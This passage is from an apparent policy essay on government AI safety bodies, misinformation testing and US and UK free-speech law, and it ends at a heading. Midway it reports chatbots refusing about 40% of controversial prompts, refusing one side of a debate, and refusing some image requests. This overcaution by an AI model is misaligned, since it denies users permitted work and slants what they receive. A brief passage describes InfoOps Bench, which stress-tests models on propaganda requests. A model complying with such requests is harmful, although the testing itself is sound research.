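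Government pressure matters most where the developer wouldn't otherwise have changed anything. In case A, customers want the correct registration deadline, so the developer already has reasons to fix the error. In case D, most customers can't tell which answer is better and few will leave over it, so even a small worry about the government could determine which answer the developer chooses.

A developer might also change an answer because its engineers found the body's evidence convincing. Officials do nothing wrong when they persuade a company that it has made a mistake. An outsider who sees only the new answer can't tell whether the company was persuaded or afraid, and American judges have struggled to distinguish persuasion from coercion for more than sixty years.

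### What American courts prohibit

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government but leaves private companies free to decide what they publish. Judges therefore have to work out when the government is responsible for a company's decision.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission created to protect young people's morals. The commission could not ban books or punish sellers, but it wrote to distributors listing books it thought unfit for readers under 18 and thanking them in advance for their cooperation. The letters mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and it sent the lists to the police. A policeman visited one wholesaler to ask what he had done about the notices, and the wholesaler withdrew the books. The Court ruled 8–1 for the publishers. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard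 officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. He also objected that the commission had given the publishers no hearing.

Like the commission, an AI safety body would have no power to punish and would send its list of faults to an intermediary. But the police visits have no obvious equivalent, and without them the wholesaler might well have ignored the notices.

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *NRA v. Vullo* (May 2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its breaches of insurance law if it stopped covering gun groups. The court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may argue forcefully for their views and criticise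 other people's, but they may not say or do anything that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech.

Lower courts had developed four factors for deciding this, and the justices treated them as useful guides:

- the wording and tone of the official's message
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company
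- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the message referred to adverse consequences.

Although the NRA won on the legal principle, the appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law in 2018 had not made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided a much larger dispute, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued federal officials over pressure on platforms about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court voted six to three to throw out a lower court's order against the officials because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires an injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court could remedy. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

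The majority wanted much more detailed proof than the plaintiffs had. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, each plaintiff needed to link one official or agency to pressure on one platform over one subject, and to show that the platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that subject only afterwards. Some platforms had begun to suppress the plaintiffs' posts about COVID-19 before the officials contacted them. The majority accepted that officials "played a role" in at least some decisions, but thought the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment. Howe wrote in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that the plaintiffs lost because they lacked a "concrete link". Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, thought at least one plaintiff had shown enough. He considered the White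 House's messages to Facebook subtler than Vullo's conduct but just as coercive.

Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that challenging "backdoor censorship" had become "a lot harder". Challenging it would be harder still with chatbots. When a platform removes a post, its author knows what has gone and roughly when, but retraining a model may change thousands of answers at once for many reasons, and the people who would have read the old answers don't know what they have missed. The *Murthy* majority also rejected the idea that people can sue just because they wanted to hear someone else's censored speech.

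The developer would be the most natural party to sue over government pressure, but a company that gave in to keep the government's goodwill is unlikely to do so. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

### How the *Murthy* litigation ended

The case returned to Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana, who let the plaintiffs look for more evidence of standing. Donald Trump then signed an order on his first day back as president accusing the previous administration of censorship. The government no longer wanted to defend the officials. The parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

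The settlement is a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing their decisions about content. The ban lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube). Officials may still give the platforms information and tell them that a post is false, as long as they don't attach a threat.

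The two sides also agreed that calling speech "misinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection. They expressly made no admissions about the original allegations. The Missouri Attorney General's Office nevertheless announced that the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, pointed out that the passage only restates the plaintiffs' allegations. She has an interest in the dispute, because she wrote for a research partnership that congressional Republicans accuse of aiding censorship, but the text of the decree supports her reading.

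The Justice Department (2026) relied on the district court's earlier finding that officials had probably caused some plaintiffs to lose their accounts, although the Supreme Court majority had written that many of the district court's findings appeared to be clearly wrong. No final judgment has therefore established whether the Biden administration violated the First Amendment.

The decree gives AI users almost no protection. It does not bind NIST, and none of the five platforms it names is a chatbot. Even if a plaintiff proved a breach, the court could only declare the officials' statements void and order them withdrawn, which would not reverse any retraining a developer had already done.

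DiResta also describes a second settlement, from April 2026, that is closer to model testing. The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative news sites, had sued the State Department because it funded or promoted two organisations that rated their reliability. They argued that this made the government responsible when advertisers relied on the ratings. The department replied that it had never funded or promoted tools aimed at Americans. No court ruled on the plaintiffs' theory. The settlement bars the department until January 2036 from funding or recommending tools intended to suppress, downgrade or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. A safety body that graded a chatbot's truthfulness would be issuing the rating itself, so plaintiffs in a similar lawsuit would not have to show that the government was responsible for someone else's ratings.

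### Applying the test to CAISI

Suppose CAISI scored an American company's model on false claims and sent the company a technical report. The four factors point in different directions.

The wording of a test report would probably be harmless, since such reports are dry and full of percentages. The tone could change if officials added a covering letter asking when the company would correct its answers and, as the Rhode Island commission did, thanking it for its cooperation.

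CAISI has no regulatory authority, but the justices in *Vullo* treated such authority as relevant rather than decisive, since the Rhode Island commission had none either. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs most American export controls on advanced technology. The Cato Institute wrote later in 2026 that the administration had already imposed export controls on one leading AI company with little justification. According to the same commentary, Emil Michael, vice chair of what it calls the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". A developer that knows this may treat a letter from CAISI as more than advice.

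To learn whether the company felt threatened, a court would need its internal emails, because companies rarely admit to giving in. Courts often treat the remaining factor, a reference to adverse consequences, as the most important, and a plain test report would contain no such reference.

A court would therefore probably treat the report as lawful. It might rule differently if the same official sent the report and mentioned the company's export licence. If CAISI sent the report and someone in the White House made the threat, the plaintiffs would have trouble linking the two, because the *Murthy* majority criticised the appeals court for treating the government defendants as a single unit. Two offices could therefore split the report and the threat between them, perhaps without planning to, and leave a plaintiff with a weak case against either.

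Some Republicans want to close this gap. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), from the Wyoming congresswoman's office, describes a bill that would let injured citizens sue federal employees who "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI provider to alter its outputs because of their viewpoint. Encouragement is much broader than the threats that *Vullo* covers. A CAISI employee could probably still tell a company that its model had the wrong voting deadline, because a date isn't a viewpoint, but would take a personal legal risk by criticising the chatbot in case D. Under the bill, a user would still have to prove that the official had changed the answer, because the standing requirement comes from the Constitution.

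### Freedom of expression in Britain

Britain protects speech mainly through Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce in British courts. Article 10 covers the freedom to receive and impart information "without interference by public authority". Companies can rely on it too. In 2005, in *Salov v. Ukraine*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 doesn't prohibit people from discussing or passing on information that they strongly suspect is untrue.

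The protection has limits that American law would mostly reject. A government may interfere with expression if it meets three conditions:

- The interference is "prescribed by law", meaning that it has a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee its effects.
- It pursues one of the listed aims, which include national security, public safety, preventing disorder or crime, and protecting health.
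- It is "necessary in a democratic society", which judges take to mean that it answers a pressing need and is proportionate.

Parliament could therefore pass a narrow law against some dangerous falsehoods without breaching Article 10. An informal request could be harder to defend than such a law. If AISI told a developer that an answer on immigration was misleading and the developer changed it, the government might argue that it had not interfered with anyone's freedom of expression. But if a court found that AISI's message was interference, the government would struggle to show a clear legal basis for it.

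As in the United States, people would struggle to prove that the government had affected them. The Strasbourg court has sometimes let people challenge secret surveillance without proving that the state had watched them, because secrecy made proof impossible. A British user might try the same argument about a chatbot, but that would extend those cases considerably.

### The congressional case against AI testing

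Republicans in Congress have argued since 2023 that federal agencies used the fight against misinformation to censor Americans, and have extended the argument to AI. In December 2024, staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report on AI and free speech. According to Hageman's office, they found that the Biden administration was funding AI censorship tools and coercing developers to suppress content. They drew on evidence from FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024), in which the head of the free-speech group warned that AI regulation endangered both speech and the creation of knowledge.

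The funding is easy to document. Hageman, who sat on the subcommittee, refers in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* to multi-million-dollar National Science Foundation grants for AI tools that could restrict speech "at scale". Most public information about these grants concerns tools for finding and answering falsehoods on social media. One $5 million grant paid for a dashboard to help officials spot "trending misinformation" and "strategically correct" it. Correcting a rumour adds speech rather than restricting it, but someone could use the same tool to get posts removed.

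Coercion of AI developers is less well documented. Billy House (2025) reported in the Bloomberg article *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight* that Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, was still asking technology companies for documents about their dealings with the Biden administration on AI. The request makes sense if the committee suspected coercion, but it suggests that the committee didn't yet have enough proof.

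### CISA and the flagged posts

The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* is the fullest congressional account of officials' dealings with companies. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, released it in autumn 2025. It covers CISA, the agency that protects American networks and infrastructure, and ends with a warning about AI.

Before the 2020 election, state and local officials could send posts they thought were false to CISA, which forwarded them to the relevant platform. Staff called this "switchboarding". In one case, Maryland's election board sent CISA some tweets about postal ballots. CISA forwarded them to Twitter, which replied that it would "escalate" them and later that it had acted on them under its own policies. Brian Scully, who led the work at CISA, testified that the platforms wouldn't have moderated such posts if nobody had flagged them, and that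 his staff didn't check whether posts came from abroad.

These documents show officials making requests and a company acting on them, but they don't show a threat. The committee wrote that it had found evidence CISA "directly instructed" companies, but the document it describes is a lawyer's summary of occasions when CISA raised concerns or forwarded an email and Twitter "took action". The committee also blames the Biden administration in its report's subtitle, although the 2020 switchboarding happened under Trump and CISA stopped it in 2022, under Biden. Scully said CISA stopped because the work took too many resources.

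According to MeriTalk, CISA officials replied that the agency never censored anyone and never instructed or coerced a company. Several companies gave the committee similar answers. Meta said it made its own moderation decisions, Google said it reviewed flagged content without regard to who had sent it, and Reddit said its dealings with CISA never concerned content on its site. Companies have an obvious reason to say this, but there is some independent support. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who worked with CISA, sent the platforms more than 600 reports in 2020. The group wrote in its final report that the platforms had acted on 35% of the web links it reported, more often by labeling them than by removing them. The platforms would presumably have acted on far more if they had been taking orders.

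The committee's evidence that CISA drifted from its original purpose is stronger than its evidence of coercion. Congress created CISA unanimously in 2018 to protect networks and physical infrastructure, and its predecessor's budget request for the following year included no work on misinformation. The team that dealt with the platforms was meant to counter foreign influence, but in January 2021 CISA replaced it with a team for misinformation from any source. By November, CISA's director was describing "cognitive infrastructure" as the most critical kind. Two national associations of election officials advised CISA to stop working on misinformation because so much of it was domestic. When the committee asked for the legal basis of the work, nobody at CISA or its parent department could cite a provision.

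The partnership's rating of platforms' rules is more relevant to model testing. In August 2020 its researchers graded how thoroughly several platforms' policies covered election falsehoods. Some companies then tightened their rules, and the researchers updated the ratings. The committee sees this as pressure. The ratings probably had an effect, but the companies might also have wanted good publicity or agreed with the criticism. An official score from a safety body would carry more weight than a rating by university researchers.

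### What the Senate committee claims about NIST

The committee argues that NIST was building a "censorship apparatus" for AI, and points to three facts. NIST's Generative AI Profile listed harmful content and misinformation among the risks that companies should manage. Red-teaming traditionally means attacking a system to find security flaws, but President Biden's executive order defined it broadly enough to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". NIST also started a testing programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), while leading developers were making voluntary promises to the White House.

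All three are true, and they show that federal officials were interested in lawful content. They do not by themselves show that officials planned to suppress it, which the conclusion requires. In its discussion of NIST, the committee gives no example of an official asking a developer to change an answer. It says only that a censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time".

Some details also don't fit the claim well. ARIA's first pilot tested whether models could avoid revealing television plots, plan meals for different people and give accurate travel directions. As an example of worrying research under a programme for sharing computing power, the committee cites a Berkeley project on how well language models measure things such as income inequality and the relationships between characters in stories. The committee also cites a homeland security memo as evidence of "plans to censor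 AI", but the passages it quotes are about setting up a group of lawyers to advise on new technology.

MeriTalk describes ARIA's attention to offensive speech as part of a broader aim to reduce harm and bias. NIST presented the profile as voluntary, which answers the charge of formal censorship but only partly answers Cruz, who argues from the example of CISA that voluntary arrangements can still shape speech. He wants Congress to bar existing AI programmes, including CAISI, from curtailing speech in the name of preventing harm, and to create a way for platforms to report jawboning.

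### The British unit that flagged posts

Britain has its own precedent in the Counter Disinformation Unit, which the government set up in 2019. The unit monitored false claims online and became prominent during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its staff could refer posts to social media companies, some of which gave the unit's reports priority. The government later renamed the unit the National Security and Online Information Team and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs AISI.

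The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch criticised the unit in its 2023 report *Ministry of Truth*. The group used requests for personal data to show that officials and contractors had logged comments by critics of pandemic policy, including the Conservative MP David Davis. It argued that the unit had been justified as a response to foreign disinformation but had come to monitor domestic dissent. In 2024 the House of Commons culture committee called for an independent review of the unit's work.

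Ministers replied that the unit looked at trends and did not track individuals. They said it referred a post only if the content seemed to break the platform's own terms, that the platform then decided what to do, and that staff were not allowed to refer posts by journalists and politicians. These rules made a difference if staff followed them, but outsiders had little means of checking. Critics also sometimes confused being logged in a report with having a post removed.

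The argument revived in 2025, when the US House Judiciary Committee released emails that the renamed team had sent to TikTok during the riots of August 2024. Officials had flagged posts about asylum hotels and claims that the police treated white protesters more harshly than others. Some of that content could have inflamed a dangerous situation, but much of it was also political opinion about the government's own conduct, which free-speech law protects most strongly. The government again replied that platforms decide for themselves how to handle lawful content.

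Neither ministers nor AISI have suggested that AISI should do this work. But a developer reading an email from AISI may not clearly distinguish between two teams in the same department, particularly if the developer also negotiates with that department about AI in public services.

### Whether flagging posts resembles testing models

| | Flagging posts to a platform | Scoring a model on false claims |
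|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | What a particular person wrote | Answers to questions that officials chose |
| Who loses if the company gives way | The author and that post's readers | Anyone who asks about the subject |
| What evidence remains | A request and a missing post | A score, and a model that may have changed for many reasons |
| Who can complain | An author who knows what happened | Mainly the developer |

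Testing models is safer in that officials need no information about individual citizens. AISI can test a model with its own questions without reading anyone's posts, so it can't build a file on a critic like David Davis. It can also choose to study persuasion, which doesn't require a list of false claims, whereas a unit that flags false posts has to judge whether each one is false.

A change to a model, however, affects everybody who uses it. If an official gets one post removed, its author can still repeat the claim elsewhere, but a developer that trains its chatbot to avoid a subject does so for millions of conversations. The training can also make the model avoid related questions that nobody had complained about. Platforms have had this problem too. According to Cowboy State Daily, Facebook's filters were blocking the Wyoming health department's own public health messages, and this became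 part of the evidence in the Missouri case.

The closest parallel for AI safety bodies is how CISA and the British unit came to treat domestic speech as part of a security task, using only requests. The finding that companies sometimes acted on such requests is also relevant. We can infer little from the records about how often an AI developer would give in to pressure from a test score, because nobody has published comparable emails between a safety body and a developer.

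### The objection's premises

The case against a misinformation remit rests on five claims.

1. AI developers depend on governments enough to change lawful answers to please them.
2. A body with this remit would tell developers which disputed answers it considers wrong.
3. Officials would come to use the body's findings to influence public debate.
4. Courts and the public would be unable to stop them.
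5. The loss of lawful speech would outweigh the value of the research.

AI developers have a lot to lose by resisting government pressure. Governments regulate them, buy their products and control their exports, and the threat of further export controls in 2026 was public. But developers are rich, have good lawyers and compete for customers who dislike evasive answers. Social media platforms acted on only about a third of the links that the Election Integrity Partnership reported, so companies sometimes use their own judgment. Some developers would probably give in on some subjects, especially ones that few customers care about.

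A government safety body could cover misinformation without grading answers to disputed questions. It could study persuasion, as AISI already does, or check only settled facts such as polling dates. But it would have to resist pressure to go further, and deciding which facts are settled takes judgment, as the faulty answers in the AISI team's own list of claims showed. A written limit could rule out grading disputed answers, but British ministers haven't set one.

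**Drift into public debate.** The cases of CISA and the British unit make this claim plausible, though two examples can't show how common such drift is. Their staff may have acted in good faith. They had a mandate to protect the public, and domestic falsehoods outnumbered foreign ones, so wider monitoring looked like part of the job. A body that tests AI models would have the same reason to widen its questions. Politicians could also push it in either political direction, since a government that dislikes a model's politics can demand "neutral" answers as easily as "accurate" ones.

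A government can pressure companies over lawful speech without a safety body. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) claims that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon changed their policies in response to White House criticism in 2021, when no AI safety body existed. If misinformation were dropped from AISI's remit, ministers would still have the leverage they now get from contracts, licences and bills. Including it would also give them a regular channel to developers' engineers, a list of particular answers to complain about, and the authority of a scientific test. This would make pressure easier and more respectable, though perhaps not much more likely.

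*Vullo* gives a developer a good claim against an official who openly threatens it. The law offers very little protection against pressure that involves no threat, and *Murthy* makes it hard for users to bring a case. British law might condemn the same conduct more readily, but users would still have to find out about it. The public could be a better check than the courts if the body published its questions, its grades and its correspondence with developers, since journalists learned much of what they know about CISA and the British unit from documents. Without that disclosure, probably nobody could stop the pressure.

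**Whether the loss outweighs the gain** depends on the subject. If a safety body finds wrong voting deadlines (case A) or tests whether a model will help to impersonate a bank (case G), it puts almost no lawful opinion at risk. In case F, a developer that wants a better score might stop its model from making any video of a minister. That would hamper satirists a good deal and deceivers less, since deceivers can switch to an open model. In case D, the lost speech could include the correct answer. Opponents have a strong case that officials shouldn't grade answers like the one in case D and send developers the marks. They would need a further argument against the body checking polling dates, and they usually argue that it wouldn't stop there.

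## Government tests of political bias in AI models

Opponents of a misinformation remit add that a government that sets up a body to judge whether AI answers are true will one day hand it to a successor that may disagree about which answers are true. The Cato Institute warned late in 2026 that "this and any future administration" could easily turn its regulatory powers on a company whose model it considered "too woke", biased or a source of misinformation. People on the left and the right make those complaints about different answers, but either side could use the same power.

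The argument has four premises.

1. The power to judge truthfulness belongs to an office, so it passes to whoever wins the next election.
2. Parties disagree about what is true and about which errors matter.
3. A new government can replace the standard quickly, without asking the legislature.
4. AI developers will adjust their models to the new standard.

If all four hold, nobody should support such a power unless they would trust their political opponents with it. The United States is the best test case because the presidency changed hands in January 2025, when the AI safety body and NIST's guidance on misinformation were both still new.

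Political parties disagree about what is true, as federal vaccine advice shows. In 2024 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the agency rewrote its web page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", although no new study had overturned the earlier research. A body that graded chatbots against official advice would have had to mark the same answer right one year and unsupported the next. In case D officials revise their advice because they have learned something, whereas here the main change was in who ran the department.

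### The "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework, President Trump signed an executive order about the political content of AI models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles.

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
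- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't skew its answers towards dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must write these principles into their contracts. A supplier that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, the order allows for technical limitations and for national security exceptions.

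Trump based his case on a few embarrassing examples. One image model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. The White House (2025) also mentioned a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and another that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him saying at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

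These are anecdotes, and Google had paused its image model's pictures of people in February 2024 after public ridicule, without being ordered to. But there was some better evidence for the complaint. That same month, the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported that it had given several chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and that they declined about 40% of them. All of the chatbots refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sport, and most agreed to write one in favour. The test was small and the models are no longer in use, but it did find a slant, and the group that ran it had no stake in Trump's order.

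The White House also gave a fair answer to the charge of censorship. It wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy for ideology. Like any buyer, a government department can choose a neutral assistant for its staff without censoring anyone.

Developers usually train one main model for all their customers, so if a company retrains it to win a federal contract, the public gets the retrained version too. A developer could avoid this by leaving the underlying model alone and writing special instructions for the government's copy, which would cost little and probably satisfy most buyers. This is a commercial decision that outsiders can't easily see.

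Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, by a philosopher who studies the rule of law, argues that the order didn't change what companies may do with their products, but made ordinary ethical protections politically harder to keep by calling them "woke". The article's main example is the dispute of March 2026, when the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with a model, not the truth of its answers. It shows how hard the government will press a supplier, which matters to the premise about developers adjusting, but it doesn't show that the government would press as hard over a chatbot's politics.

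### How agencies check for slant

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that companies must measure the political bias of their models and disclose it. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, and that the guidance excludes some models, such as those a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration. The guidance lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence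 through unbiased AI principles*.

Unlike most free-speech groups, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo as too weak, because it lets suppliers evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts. She is probably right that companies will seldom fail their own tests. But self-evaluation also keeps officials from writing the test questions, the step free-speech groups fear most, so a stricter memo would have been a greater danger to speech.

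A company can measure slant without deciding which side is correct. The usual method is paired prompts. For example, a tester asks the model to make the best case for more immigration and then for less, and compares the two answers for length, quality and willingness to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political slant in autumn 2025, between the order and the guidance. The companies may have been preparing to sell to the government or responding to years of user complaints, so this is only weak evidence that developers adjusted to the order.

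Paired prompts also expose a conflict between the two principles. A tester might ask for one essay arguing that Joe Biden won the 2020 election fairly and another arguing that fraud decided it. A model that writes both with equal conviction looks neutral, but a truthful model would write the first and explain that the evidence doesn't support the second. Someone has to decide which questions have a correct answer and which have two reasonable sides, and under the order that decision falls to an employee of the agency buying the model.

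### Ideological bias as consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has gone further than the procurement rules. On 1 July 2026 it published a proposed policy statement on AI. Trump had asked for the statement in another executive order in December 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The FTC (2026) argued that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. Both commissioners voted to publish the proposal.

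Under American law a business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affects what that person does or decides about the product. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* sets out the test. The FTC's reasoning takes three steps from there:

- People who use a chatbot expect accurate and objective answers, partly because companies advertise them.
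- A developer that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal is therefore selling a different product from the one people think they are getting.
- If they had known, they might have trusted it less or chosen another one.

A company could avoid the charge by telling its users. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), the disclosure would have to be prominent and strong enough to correct any contrary impression from the company's marketing, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

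Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* called the FTC's proposal a significant new theory because it would apply false advertising rules to how companies design and train models. Free Press (2026), an American media policy campaign group, objected that the FTC would "police and then dictate" ideological truth. The group argued that the First Amendment forbids the FTC from treating a system as presumptively deceptive for departing from the government's version of the truth without disclosure.

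The theory is stronger than Free Press allows when a chatbot's owner secretly instructs it to favour a political party. Users are then deceived about what they are using, even if every sentence the chatbot writes is true. The FTC could prove the deception from the company's own instructions, without needing a list of correct answers. Case E could qualify if the developer advertised its persuasive chatbot as an impartial assistant.

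The FTC's main example is much harder to judge. The FTC wrote that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. Colorado's legislators passed the act in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The FTC therefore sees a distortion where Colorado sees a correction, and nobody can settle which it is by looking for secret instructions. Case D is also difficult, because a developer that gave way to health officials and quietly trained its chatbot to repeat their advice might please one part of the government and, on this theory, deceive its customers.

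### What the American record shows

The FTC's proposal is the clearest support for the change-of-government argument. Congress gave the FTC its power over deceptive practices in 1938. In September 2024, under Biden, the commission used that power against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. Under Trump, with no new action from Congress, it proposed to use the same provision against ideological slant.

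The record gives less support to opponents' conclusion that AI safety bodies should stay away from misinformation. Trump's officials used the government's buying power and a consumer law from the 1930s, and leaving misinformation out of a safety body's remit would have stopped neither. Biden had not built a truth-judging office for them to take over. Including misinformation in the remit would still give a hostile successor something more to use, in particular a list of questions with official answers. How much more depends on whether such a list exists, and the American safety body has already made one about China.

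### How CAISI scored Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan called for the government to evaluate leading Chinese models, including their alignment with state narratives, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* noted. CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, mostly on skills such as programming and mathematics. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, one of the headline findings was that the DeepSeek models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones. (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party.)

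The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described them as "politically sensitive questions". Despite the four-to-one ratio, most of the answers from DeepSeek's V3.1 did not repeat the party line in either language. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that the model echoed party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

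CAISI explained its scoring more fully in December 2025, when it published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It defined the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the set. CAISI calculates the percentage for each question, using the talking points attached to it, and then averages over all the questions. For example, if there are two questions with five talking points each, and the model agrees with two on the first and none on the second, its score is the average of 40% and 0%, or 20%.

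Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as an earlier DeepSeek model, and 7% in English. It scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, and warned against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones.

CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, with a higher score meaning "more censored", but it measures agreement with the party's talking points, not refusals to answer. A model that declined every question about the Tiananmen Square killings would agree with no talking points, so it could score close to zero. Other researchers have counted refusals. In a *PNAS Nexus* study reported by Desmarais (2026), researchers asked Chinese and other models more than 100 questions about state politics. The Chinese models more often refused to answer or answered inaccurately.

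*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models will help with propaganda operations. Chinese models complied with fewer requests than most Western ones, which might have been a sign of good safeguards. To check whether the models were instead refusing certain subjects, the researchers tested 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. A model that refuses these but helps with other political content is filtering by subject. For ten of the 19 models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the China claims than on other political content. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China claims (83%) than with the other political ones (70%). The researchers concluded that censorship partly explained the low compliance of models from two Chinese laboratories.

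### Whether this is a misinformation test under another name

CAISI's test for party narratives has all the parts of a misinformation test. Officials chose claims they consider "inaccurate and misleading", which is nearly the standard definition of misinformation. They questioned named models, graded the answers and published the results. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick accused CAISI's predecessor of censorship. In September he cited CAISI's evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

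However, the narratives come from an identifiable foreign government that punishes people for contradicting them, so CAISI didn't have to decide which side of an American argument was right. Many of the questions presumably have settled answers, but others mix fact with politics. For instance, whether Taiwan is a country depends partly on how one defines a country, and the US government has its own official position on it.

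The risk of jawboning would be greater if CAISI tested American companies. CAISI has little leverage over DeepSeek, which doesn't depend on American contracts or goodwill, so a bad score works mainly as a warning to buyers. If CAISI published the same kind of score for OpenAI or Anthropic, the company would have strong reasons to change its models' answers. An official could replace the list of Chinese Communist Party talking points with a list of "woke" or vaccine-sceptical ones and calculate the score the same way.

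Such a test would find some bias in American models too, even on China. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, audited four leading models and found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly. It is therefore too simple to say that foreign models carry propaganda and domestic ones don't. CAISI's published mandate nevertheless limits its concern with foreign influence to adversaries' systems.

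CAISI seems to have stopped publishing these scores. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave no score for narratives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. CAISI may have dropped the test, may be running it privately, or may have had more urgent things to measure in a year when models became able to attack networks.

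### China, India and Turkey

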